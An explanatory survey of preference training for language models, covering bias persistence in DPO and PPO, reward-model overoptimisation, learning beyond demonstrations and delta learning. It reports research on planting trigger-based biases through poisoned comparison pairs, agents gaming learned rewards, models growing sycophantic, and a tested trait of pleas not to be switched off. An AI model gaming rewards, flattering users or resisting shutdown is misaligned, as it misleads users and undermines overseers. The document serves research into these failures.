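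Training on comparisons changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues used PPO, DPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO that needs no reference model) on two popular datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, support for immigration rose by 11 points with PPO and by 2 with DPO. They call the overall drift minimal, which slightly understates it, since SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

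Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected replies usually take much the same stance and differ in length, tone or writing style. To test it, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained on these pairs twice, first labelling the supportive reply as chosen and then the opposing one. The table gives the results for the Llama model trained on WildChat, in percentage points.

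| Topic and method | Rise in support when supportive replies win | Rise in opposition when opposing replies win |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, DPO | 53 | 46 |
| Immigration, SimPO | 15 | 2 |
| Immigration, PPO | 0 | 8 |
| Abortion, DPO | 84 | 90 |
| Abortion, SimPO | 43 | 0 |
| Abortion, PPO | −1 | 1 |

DPO moved the model a long way when the replies contrasted clearly, so the narrow pool of replies is a good explanation for DPO's small effect on ordinary data. It is a weaker explanation for PPO's small effect, because PPO barely moved the model even when the replies contrasted clearly. Bhatia and colleagues attribute that to PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a lighter penalty did allow larger shifts. They also suggest that DPO can shift a model only partway towards a stance it rarely took before. The immigration figures fit that suggestion, but the 90-point swing against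 abortion does not.

A similar pattern appears in much larger models. In 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions trained only on example replies after their initial training. Each model's two versions scored similarly on refusals, unsafe replies, ethical dilemmas and cheating at coding tasks. The team was surprised and warned against assuming the same of other model families. The team did not examine the comparison data, so a narrow pool of outputs is only one possible reason for the similarity.

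If these findings are typical, a slant that a model learns from its example conversations will usually survive the comparisons mostly intact.

### When the better replies carry the bias

A trait that does vary across the pool can grow instead. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built models whose better replies also had an unwanted trait, which the paper calls a strong bias-quality correlation. In the main experiments, the trait was repeated use of the word "AI". The models used the word in helpful, safe replies and mostly left it out of unhelpful or harmful ones. Most of these models did so mainly when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, but a version without a trigger shows the effect more simply.

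The policy wrote four replies to each prompt, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers paired the top and bottom replies, trained a reward model on the pairs, and used it for best-of-N sampling. The first row below gives the share of selected replies that contained the word. The second gives the share that would result if the reward model picked a biased reply whenever one was available, assuming each draw has the same 45.4% chance of being biased.

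| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed bias rate | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Highest possible rate | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

The observed rate stays close to the ceiling throughout. Full training had an even stronger effect on the model with the trigger. PPO and DPO both raised its bias rate from 19.4% to 100%, while the quality of its replies improved.

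Human raters made the same kind of choices as GPT-4.1. Twenty people each looked at 50 prompts, with four replies per prompt from the trigger-based model, and picked the best and worst reply. In 36.05% of the pairs, the best reply was biased and the worst was not. The reverse happened in 1.31%. In the rest, both replies or neither had the bias, so those pairs didn't show a preference for or against it.

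When GPT-4.1 compared two replies with similar content, only one of which contained the word "AI", it preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's own rankings preferred the one with the word in 76.9% of such pairs. The invented example of hostility and clarity in the previous section showed how such a reversal could happen, and in GPT-4.1's rankings the word nearly always accompanied the better reply.

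Whether the bias rate rises depends on how strongly bias correlates with quality. When Hahm and colleagues made the biased replies only slightly better than the others, the bias rate still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as N went from 1 to 16. When the two kinds of reply were about equally good, the bias rate did not rise, and the unbiased reply won slightly more often.

The effect extends beyond harmless words. The team repeated the best-of-N test with nine other traits, including claims that one sex is superior, praise of military strength, promotion of Coca-Cola and pleas by the model not to be switched off, and all nine became more common. Results were similar for a version built on a Llama model instead of Qwen, where the rate rose from 24.4% to 78.2%.

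### Fair reward models and ordinary policies

Using a reward model that never saw the biased comparisons may not avoid the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public ones. When content was held constant, all four scored the version with the word "AI" higher in only 13% to 30% of pairs. Even so, best-of-N sampling with each of them raised the bias rate.

The scores from one of the four, Skywork-Reward, show why. In the matched pairs, mentioning "AI" lowered a reply's score by about 4.5 points on average. But among the replies that the biased policy wrote, the ones with the bias scored about 31 points higher than the ones without it, because they were so much better in other ways. The penalty for the word was far too small to offset that. The reward model's choices are hard to call mistaken, since a helpful answer that keeps mentioning AI is better than a harmful one that doesn't. The pool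 rarely contained a reply that was both helpful and free of the bias.

The researchers also tested the reverse combination, a biased reward model with an ordinary policy. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations and confirmed that the models' better replies did not tend to mention AI. They then trained reward models on the biased comparisons and ran PPO. When reply quality peaked, the bias rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in the Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the Llama model. Both increases are much smaller than those in the main experiments, and the Llama increase is only 20 replies out of 500, not far beyond what chance might produce. The biased comparisons can evidently pass on the bias, but most of the near-total bias in the main experiments depends on a policy that writes well mainly when its replies are biased.

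In another test, the team added to the ordinary HH-RLHF data a small proportion of pairs in which a biased response beat an unbiased one. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, best-of-N sampling amplified the bias about as much as with the original biased dataset. This is probably because few ordinary pairs differ in their use of the word "AI", so most of the information about it would come from the added pairs, in which the biased response always wins.

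### Attempts to remove the bias

Iterative RLHF, in which developers retrain the reward model on replies from the latest policy, eventually reduced the bias. In each round, Hahm and colleagues had the best policy so far answer 2,560 new prompts, ranked its replies, and added the new pairs to the old ones. They then trained a new reward model and restarted training from the initial policy. The bias came to dominate as before in the first three rounds, grew more slowly in the fourth, and stayed much lower in the fifth. Reply quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

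The make-up of the pairs explains at least part of this. By the fifth round, both replies were biased in 64.5% of pairs, up from 3.1%, because the biased policies had filled the pool with replies that shared the trait. The trait therefore distinguished the winner from the loser less often. The share of harmful pairs, in which only the winner was biased, fell from 41.2% to 16.9%, but their number rose from roughly 2,100 to 2,600, based on the number of prompts in each round.

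Something besides dilution may have contributed, since 5% was enough in the other test. Raters who compared two replies full of the word "AI" might also have preferred the one that used it less. The reward model would then have learned to favour milder use of the word, but the experiment did not test this.

The team also tried three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features:

- InfoRM compresses its internal description of a reply, keeping only what helps to predict the rater's choice.
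- WARM averages the weights of several reward models that share a starting point but had different training settings.
- RRM adds pairs in which the losing reply comes from a different prompt, so that irrelevant traits appear more evenly among winners and losers.

The table shows how often each reward model preferred the version with "AI" in matched pairs, how high the bias rate went under PPO, and how often the trained policy's replies beat those of the initial policy. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

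| Reward model | Preferred "AI" version | Highest bias rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | over 90% |

InfoRM and RRM slowed the growth of the bias, but they also limited the improvement in quality. WARM improved quality a great deal but did not stop the bias, and it preferred the word even more often than the ordinary reward model did. All three failed under best-of-N sampling, where bias and quality rose together. InfoRM's failure makes sense because it keeps predictive information, and the word did help to predict the rater's choice. RRM's extra pairs only partly balanced the data. Only the winner was biased in 10.3% of them, and only the loser in 4.1%.

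The experimental design may partly explain the loss of quality. These policies had learned to write good replies mainly with the bias included, so discouraging the bias also discouraged good replies. A model that already writes good unbiased replies might lose less. On the *Alignment Tampering* project page, the researchers conclude that changing the reward model is unlikely to be enough, and that developers will probably need to separate quality from the bias when they generate replies, label them or train the policy.

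The problem is also hard to detect. Hahm and colleagues sampled 512 replies per prompt and checked whether they fell into two distinct clusters with different rewards. This test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and only two for an ordinary one. But it did not reliably identify which prompts set off the bias, and 56% of the prompts it flagged were false alarms.

### Does the correlation arise in ordinary training?

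Hahm and colleagues engineered the correlation, and they say it is an open question whether it emerges naturally in standard training. Ordinary datasets contain similar but much weaker correlations. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several widely used Skywork reward models. People chose a reply formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when the other reply wasn't, and a reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

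In the *weak* version of the engineered experiment, the biased reply won 97% of the pairs in which only one reply was biased. Pairing the best of four replies with the worst exaggerates that figure, but the gap is still very large. The engineered results therefore show what a strong correlation can do and give little idea of the effect of an ordinary one.

A loose correlation may still matter if reward models exaggerate it. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote replies to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. These traits had a mild negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12 on average) but a clear positive correlation with the preferences of a reward model (+0.36). The reward model may have learned to favor these traits from its training data, though it could also have inherited some of these leanings from the language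 model it was built on.

Natural correlations can be surprising. Movva and colleagues report that in Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowers a reply's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could learn to penalize that emphasis everywhere, including in answers to people who had asked about sustainability. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) regard such entanglement as normal: unwanted features usually carry some information about quality, and they also correlate with each other.

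Using several models to write the replies can also create a correlation between style and ranking. If a stronger model writes every chosen reply and the model in training writes every rejected one, any mannerism of the stronger model, however trivial, becomes associated with being chosen. *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises a related concern, that reward models may favour the familiar style of the language models whose replies make up their training data.

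*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such arrangements by training six models of seven to eight billion parameters with DPO and measuring how often each gave a harmful answer to a jailbreak. The models were safest when they wrote both replies in every pair and a reward model picked the winner. They were least safe when the winning replies came directly from people or stronger models. With GPT-4o's replies as the winners, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, which suggests that the model was learning an easy way to tell the two writers apart and little about safety.

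Those arrangements differ in how the winner was chosen as well as in who wrote the replies. A fairer comparison is with pools written by six or eleven models, where a reward model again picked the winner. Training on these pools gave better results than automatically favouring the stronger model, but the trained model was still less safe than one trained on its own replies. On general knowledge and reasoning tests, who wrote the replies made almost no difference. Using a single author therefore has an advantage for safety training, because its mannerisms cancel out in the comparisons, but any harmful habits that are equally constant cancel out too.

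## When does learning from rankings reach past the best output ranked?

A system trained on rankings of flawed outputs can sometimes do better than any of them. The idea comes from work on robots and video games, where an agent that only copies a poor teacher also performs poorly. Researchers have since tried it on language models, and one experiment pushed a harmless style far beyond the training examples.

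### Learning from poor demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. The usual methods look for one that makes the demonstrations close to ideal, so an agent trained on it behaves much like the demonstrator, faults included.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) proposed T-REX, a method that learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The function only has to reproduce their order. Suppose a robot covers one, two and three metres in three attempts. A reward function chosen to make the best attempt optimal would set three metres as the goal. One that reproduces the ranking may instead reward every metre, so ten metres would score higher than three. As with the hostile replies, a function that peaks at the best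 attempt would also fit the ranking, so T-REX relies on the network learning the simpler pattern, in which reward rises with distance.

A neural network scores each moment of a demonstration, and the scores add up to a total, R. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with totals in place of single scores:

loss = −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)).

A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, which is an old problem for inverse reinforcement learning, but it can't explain a ranking.

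Brown and colleagues made their demonstrations by training agents with PPO on the true reward and recording them at intervals, long before they performed well. For three simulated walking robots, they kept only the worst 9 to 40 recordings. For each of eight Atari games, they used 12 recordings and hid the on-screen score. The reward network learned from short clips. In most of the games, the clip from the better recording never started earlier than the clip from the worse one, which biased the network toward higher scores for later stages of play. New agents then trained only on the learned reward and, for the robots, a standard penalty on effort.

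With the worst recordings of a robot called HalfCheetah, the best demonstration covered a distance of 12.5 and the new agent covered 46.9. With better recordings, the best demonstration covered 89.9 and the new agent covered 143.4. An agent trained on the true reward reached 199.1. The table gives the Atari scores, including those of a method that imitates the demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation |
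|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance, but T-REX still scored far higher than imitation.

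Brown and colleagues also compared the learned reward's predictions with the true scores of play much better than any demonstration. The predictions were accurate in five games. In Space Invaders, the moment with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved. The Q*bert result is less impressive than it looks, because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly and the agent got most of its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

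Several of T-REX's failures were in maze games, where a move that helps in one place can be useless in another. The agent scored zero on Hero, a maze game with several objectives. When trained on recordings of novice human players, T-REX also scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and less than half the best player's score on Ms Pacman. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones. T-REX also did badly with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The best of 40 demonstrations covered a distance of 54.6 and the trained agent only 7.3, apparently because the learned reward didn't match the true one closely enough.

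T-REX can outperform the best demonstration even when the rankings are noisy. Paid workers who watched pairs of recordings ranked them correctly between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed completely on Enduro, where the workers' rankings were least accurate.

### Rankings made by adding noise

T-REX needs someone to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed that step with D-REX. An agent first learns to copy unranked demonstrations. The researchers then make it act at random some of the time and rank the less random results higher, assuming that more randomness means worse play. For Atari games, they used five levels, from 2% to 100% random actions.

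The learned reward is higher for behaviours that become rarer as the noise increases, and is unaffected by those that are equally common at every noise level. This is useful for ignoring the scenery in a video game, but a fault that the demonstrator shows equally at every noise level would also go unpenalised.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including two robot tasks where it scored 77% and 418% higher. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. On Q*bert, it found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

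The same paper proves a condition under which an agent is sure to do better than the demonstrator. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most one. The condition is

best possible total − demonstrator's average total > policy gap + 2 × largest reward error / (1 − γ).

The policy gap measures how far the new agent's behaviour differs from ideal behaviour. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the reward is wrong by up to 0.01 at any step, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator must fall short of the best possible total by more than 2. A worse demonstrator is easier to beat, and long tasks require a more accurate reward. A chatbot reply that receives a single score corresponds to γ = 0, where the last term is twice the largest error.

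The guarantee is only to beat the demonstrations' average, which may be well below the best demonstration. It also depends on the largest error across all possible situations, including those that no demonstration reached. A developer who knew that the error was small in those situations would already know that the reward extrapolates well.

Even a correct ranking can lead a reward model to misjudge how much better one output is than another. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, point out that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. With three recordings, its loss pulls the middle one's score to halfway between the other two, whether that recording had 50% noise or 1%. When they instead fitted a curve to how performance falls as noise increases, the learned reward's correlation with the true reward rose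 from about 0.75 to about 0.95.

### An experiment with bold headings

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two replies, the "delta", even when both are worse than what it already writes. Imitating the better reply should then not help, but training on the comparison should take the model beyond that reply's quality.

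They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a reply, which is easy to count. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct prompts that asked for bolded sections without specifying how many. Before this training, the model averaged 5.9 per reply. To create the training data, they told the same model exactly how many sections to write and checked the results automatically. They then trained it either to imitate replies or, with DPO, to prefer one kind of reply over another.

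| Training | Average sections per reply |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate replies with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| Imitate replies with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Imitate replies with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 3 | 6.1 |

No preferred reply had more than three headings, yet the trained model wrote 81. In one published example, it turned almost every word into a heading. The model evidently learned that more headings are better, not that three is the right number.

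The run with the labels reversed is more relevant to harmful styles, because it resembles a pool of hostile replies in which the milder one always wins. The preferred replies had two headings, but the trained model averaged 1.1, below the mildest example. Under the squared reward function from the hostility example, it should have settled at two. The prompt asked for bolded sections, so the model had little room to go lower than it did.

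The result for headings may not carry over to hostility, because a heading is a single, visible feature and hostility may be several. Geng and colleagues also tried eight combinations of DPO settings and reported the best, so a typical run may go less far. Imitation also overshot its examples when they had nine headings, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

### Training on replies from smaller models

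Quality is harder to define than the number of headings, so Geng and colleagues used model size as a proxy. They used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on example replies, to prefer a small model's replies to those of an even smaller one. No person or judge model compared the replies. The table shows average scores on 11 standard tests. Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 57.2 before this training.

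| Preferred replies from | Rejected replies from | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |

The last result slightly exceeds the 63.0 that the student reached with the original Tülu 3 comparisons, which used replies from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labels. This result has attracted the most attention, but the 3B Qwen model was already as good as the student on average. The other two rows are clearer evidence because both teachers were worse than the student.

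The contrast with imitation is clearest on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The student initially got 76.0% right, the 3B Llama model 75.7% and the 1B model 44.4%. Imitating the 3B model's replies lowered the student's score to 70.3%, and imitating the 1B model's lowered it to 46.4%. Training the student to prefer the 3B model's replies to the 1B model's raised its score from 76.0% to 81.5%. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found the same pattern in reasoning tasks, where imitating a 7B model's solutions made the student worse, but learning to prefer them to a 3B model's solutions still helped.

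Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. A bigger gap in quality between the two replies generally led to a better student, but the gains levelled off once the gap reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Two pairings made the student worse, both of which preferred the 72B model's replies, in one case to the 32B's and in the other to the 14B's. In both, the rejected replies were far better than the student's own, and training made the student less likely to write either the preferred or the rejected kind.

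The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, had a related problem. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that replacing the models that wrote the replies with better ones brought no improvement, probably because the replies were all good and differed too little. According to Geng and Lambert's *Research in the Wild* (2026), the developers solved this by putting weak models back into the pool, using the worst reply as the rejected one, and adding pairs of replies from a large and a small model. The developers of SmolLM3, another open model, did something similar. One side effect was a bias towards length, because the preferred replies were often much longer.

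Other researchers have had less success. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained a one-billion-parameter Olmo model on pairs from a single larger and smaller model. Averaged over several such pairings, its scores fell by 0.1 points, compared with a gain of 4.8 from replies by many models that a judge had ranked. They attribute this to mannerisms that identify the writer. If the larger model uses some feature in a share p of its replies and the smaller model in a share q, a guess based on that feature alone finds the preferred reply with accuracy

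1/2 + |p − q| / 2.

With shares of 90% and 30%, the result is 80%, so the student can satisfy most of the comparisons by copying a habit. In one dataset, a simple classifier that saw only formatting could perfectly separate the two models' answers to mathematics problems. Drawing the replies from nine models, still without a judge, helped three of four students, but they still did much worse than students trained on the judged data.

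It is unclear why Geng and colleagues had so much more success with single pairings. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which pairs from a 7B and a 3B search agent lowered an 8B student's score by 1.3 points on a test of multi-step questions. Evidently, a gap in quality between the paired outputs isn't enough by itself to improve the student.

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

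Geng and colleagues prove that learning from a difference can work in logistic regression, a much simpler setting where a model sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum of features. The weights define a direction in space, and the model's accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the perfect classifier's. When a student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's, it moves on average along the difference between the two teachers' directions.

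Suppose the perfect classifier is (1, 0, 0). The student is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the better teacher (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the weaker teacher (0.3, 0, 0.95). They are about 80%, 70% and 60% accurate. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the better one gives (0.3, 0, −0.15). Adding this to the student gives (1.1, 0.6, −0.15), which is about 84% accurate. The teachers have similar errors in the third coordinate, so the subtraction removes most of that error.

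Now suppose the better teacher makes the student's own mistake, so that it is (0.6, 0.8, 0). It is still 70% accurate and still better than the other teacher, but the same step brings the student down to about 68%. The theorem's condition captures both cases:

(c − r) × (1 − s²) − s × overlap > 0.

Here c, r and s are the cosines of the angles that the preferred teacher, the rejected teacher and the student make with the perfect classifier. The overlap is large when the preferred teacher has more of the student's error than the rejected teacher does. When the condition holds, a suitable amount of training improves the student, but training for too long can also build up the teachers' errors.

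With many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely overlap much. Geng and colleagues calculate that, with the accuracies above and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs would improve the student. But language models learn from much the same text, so their errors are probably more closely related than those of randomly chosen teachers. If both teachers are equally hostile, the hostility cancels along with their other shared errors, and the student keeps whatever hostility it had.

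*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) takes its difference from a single small model, before and after preference training. The reward for a larger model is the small model's implicit reward, as in DPO:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(small model after / small model before).

The larger model should not pick up habits from this reward that the small model already had before preference training, because those cancel out, but it could pick up habits that the small model acquired during that training.

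### What has to hold for a hostile model

The successful cases suggest three conditions for producing replies better than the best one in the pool, and a hostile base model may or may not meet them.

The rankings have to favor the same direction consistently. In the headings experiment, the preferred reply always had one more heading, and the labels contained no errors. The T-REX demonstrations mostly came from a single, steadily improving agent, and ordering them by when the agent produced them worked about as well as ranking them by score. The rankings of secular replies in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues were far less clear, which may be why those models hardly changed. In the hostility example, a rater who always prefers the milder reply would produce consistent rankings. Raters who often choose a sneering reply because it is correct would make the rankings less consistent.

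The direction of improvement learned from the rankings also has to remain good beyond the data. For a running robot, further is always better, but adding headings to a reply stops being useful well before there are 81. Reducing hostility improves a reply until it is courteous, but the reward model may have learned from the ranking to reward something slightly different, such as gentleness. A reply can keep getting gentler by leaving out criticism that the user needs to hear, so a model trained with that reward could end up flattering people.

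Finally, the learner has to be able to produce the better output. Llama could already write any number of headings, and the game-playing agents could discover new moves by trial and error. In the hostility example, the base model wrote the courteous reply often enough for training to build on. Suppose it had written that reply only once in a million times. With minus s as the reward and β = 1, courteous replies would make up 0.04% of the output, and about 70% would be the mildest of the hostile ones. Raising β to 3 would in theory bring the courteous share to 93%, but PPO can only reinforce replies that the policy writes, and it might never write this one.

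Before training, a developer can check the last condition by sampling replies, or by asking the model to be polite and seeing whether it can. The second condition is the hardest to check because it concerns replies that nobody has ranked.

### When the winners have more of the unwanted style

The headings experiment doesn't depend on headings being desirable. If raters slightly preferred the more flattering of two mildly flattering replies, the same process could produce a model that flatters far more than either reply.

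Something like this may have happened to Geng and colleagues' best model, whose average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They suggest that this is because the 3B Qwen model, which wrote the preferred replies, is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so training favored the less safe model's replies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B Llama model is harder to jailbreak than the 1B, and the score of the student trained on that pair still fell to 82.0. Training on the original Tülu 3 comparisons also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause.

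Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models factual questions, challenged the correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often each model switched to a wrong one. The 7B Olmo 3 model switched 12% of the time before preference training, and 35% of the time after training on pairs with Qwen3-32B's reply ranked above Qwen3-0.6B's. The larger Qwen model switches to a wrong answer 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Across 15 pairings of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate.

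A rater reading the training pairs one at a time would have found nothing to object to. Blank and colleagues found no example of a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and the preferred replies agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs made little difference, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Imitating the preferred replies produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which again suggests that the student learns from the difference between the teachers.

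When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, the rate fell from 12% to 0.6%. The student was then learning to prefer the replies of a model about a fiftieth the size of the other, so reversing the labels to lower the rate would probably also lower the student's quality.

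## When does a reward model misjudge outputs unlike those it was ranked on?

Developers usually test a reward model on comparison pairs held back from its training data. These pairs come from the same pool as the training pairs, so high accuracy on them is only weak evidence that the model judges other kinds of reply well. Training the policy then moves it towards whatever replies the reward model scores highest, and these may be of a kind the pool rarely or never contained.

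### Why a small average error can be costly

A reward model with a tiny error can still lead to large regret. The error is the average gap between the model's scores and the true rewards, usually measured on the base model's replies. Regret is the true reward a developer loses by training the policy on those scores instead of the true rewards.

Suppose that half of the base model's replies are adequate, with a true reward of 0, and nearly all the rest are good, with a true reward of 1. One reply in a thousand rambles on for pages and has a true reward of −5. The reward model scores the adequate and good replies correctly, but it has picked up from them that longer replies tend to be better, so it gives the rambling ones +5. Its average error is 0.01, and only about one test pair in 500 contains a rambling reply. The formula for the optimal trained policy then gives these results:

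| Optimisation strength (β) | Share of rambling replies | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 7.4% | 1.05 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 84% | 4.34 | −4.06 | 4.94 |

Light training against the reward model improves the policy a little, but harder training ruins it while its reward score keeps rising. The reward model's error was small only when averaged over the base model's replies. At β = 2, the policy produces rambling replies 840 times as often as the base model did, so the average error over its own replies is also 840 times as large, up from 0.01 to 8.4.

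More generally, training can multiply the average error by at most the largest factor by which it makes any reply more common. A penalty on KL divergence limits that factor only loosely, because the divergence averages the logarithms of these factors across replies. The divergence in the last row is just 5.4, about what best-of-N sampling reaches with N = 600.

One theoretical response is to train the policy on a pessimistic estimate of the reward, which lowers the scores of replies that the comparisons give little information about. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, cite a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that this can succeed where training on the best-fitting reward fails, if the comparisons cover the right replies.

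### High accuracy from the wrong feature

The rambling replies were a made-up example, but simulated robots fail in much the same way. Tien, He and colleagues (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022) studied learned rewards that rely on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. The three tasks were reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers produced attempts of varying quality by making a well-trained robot act at random some of the time. They then trained a reward network on 52,326 comparisons, all labelled correctly, and trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

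| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate when trained on the learned reward | Success rate when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the failing robot than for the successful one, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the failing robot's average score was 277 and the successful robot's was 124.

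The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and towards the back of the head. Almost every attempt in the training data approached the mouth from the front, where a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth means a closer spoon. The reward network learned to give higher reward for a smaller signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast, because speed had been slightly correlated with reward in the training data. The same reward network correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach when the arm wasn't spinning.

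Unlike the pool of hostile replies, these datasets contained plenty of successful attempts, but they lacked examples of the particular bad behaviour that later emerged in training. Adding courteous replies to a hostile pool might therefore not be enough. If the reward model has learned to reward gentleness, it may also need training examples in which fawning replies are ranked low.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, helped the reaching robot almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose reward network was misusing a relevant input. In another version of the feeding task, hiding relevant information about the food on the spoon from the reward network cut success from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same restricted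 view, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

Tien and colleagues trained their reward networks from scratch. A reward model built from a language model starts with far more information about what people value. This could make such crude mistakes rarer, but it could also introduce different ones.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

The standard measurements for language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have been expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, on which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with three million to three billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or PPO, and checked the results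 with the gold model.

The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold scores well:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how fast the policy improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to N of about 1,400, and would return to zero at d = 5. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

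Larger reward models had a smaller b, so optimisation against them stayed useful for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't overoptimise more. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL result may depend on their settings.

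Random error alone would not produce the fall. Suppose that a proxy score is the true reward plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that when selection raises the proxy score by some amount, the true reward rises on average by that amount multiplied by

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error).

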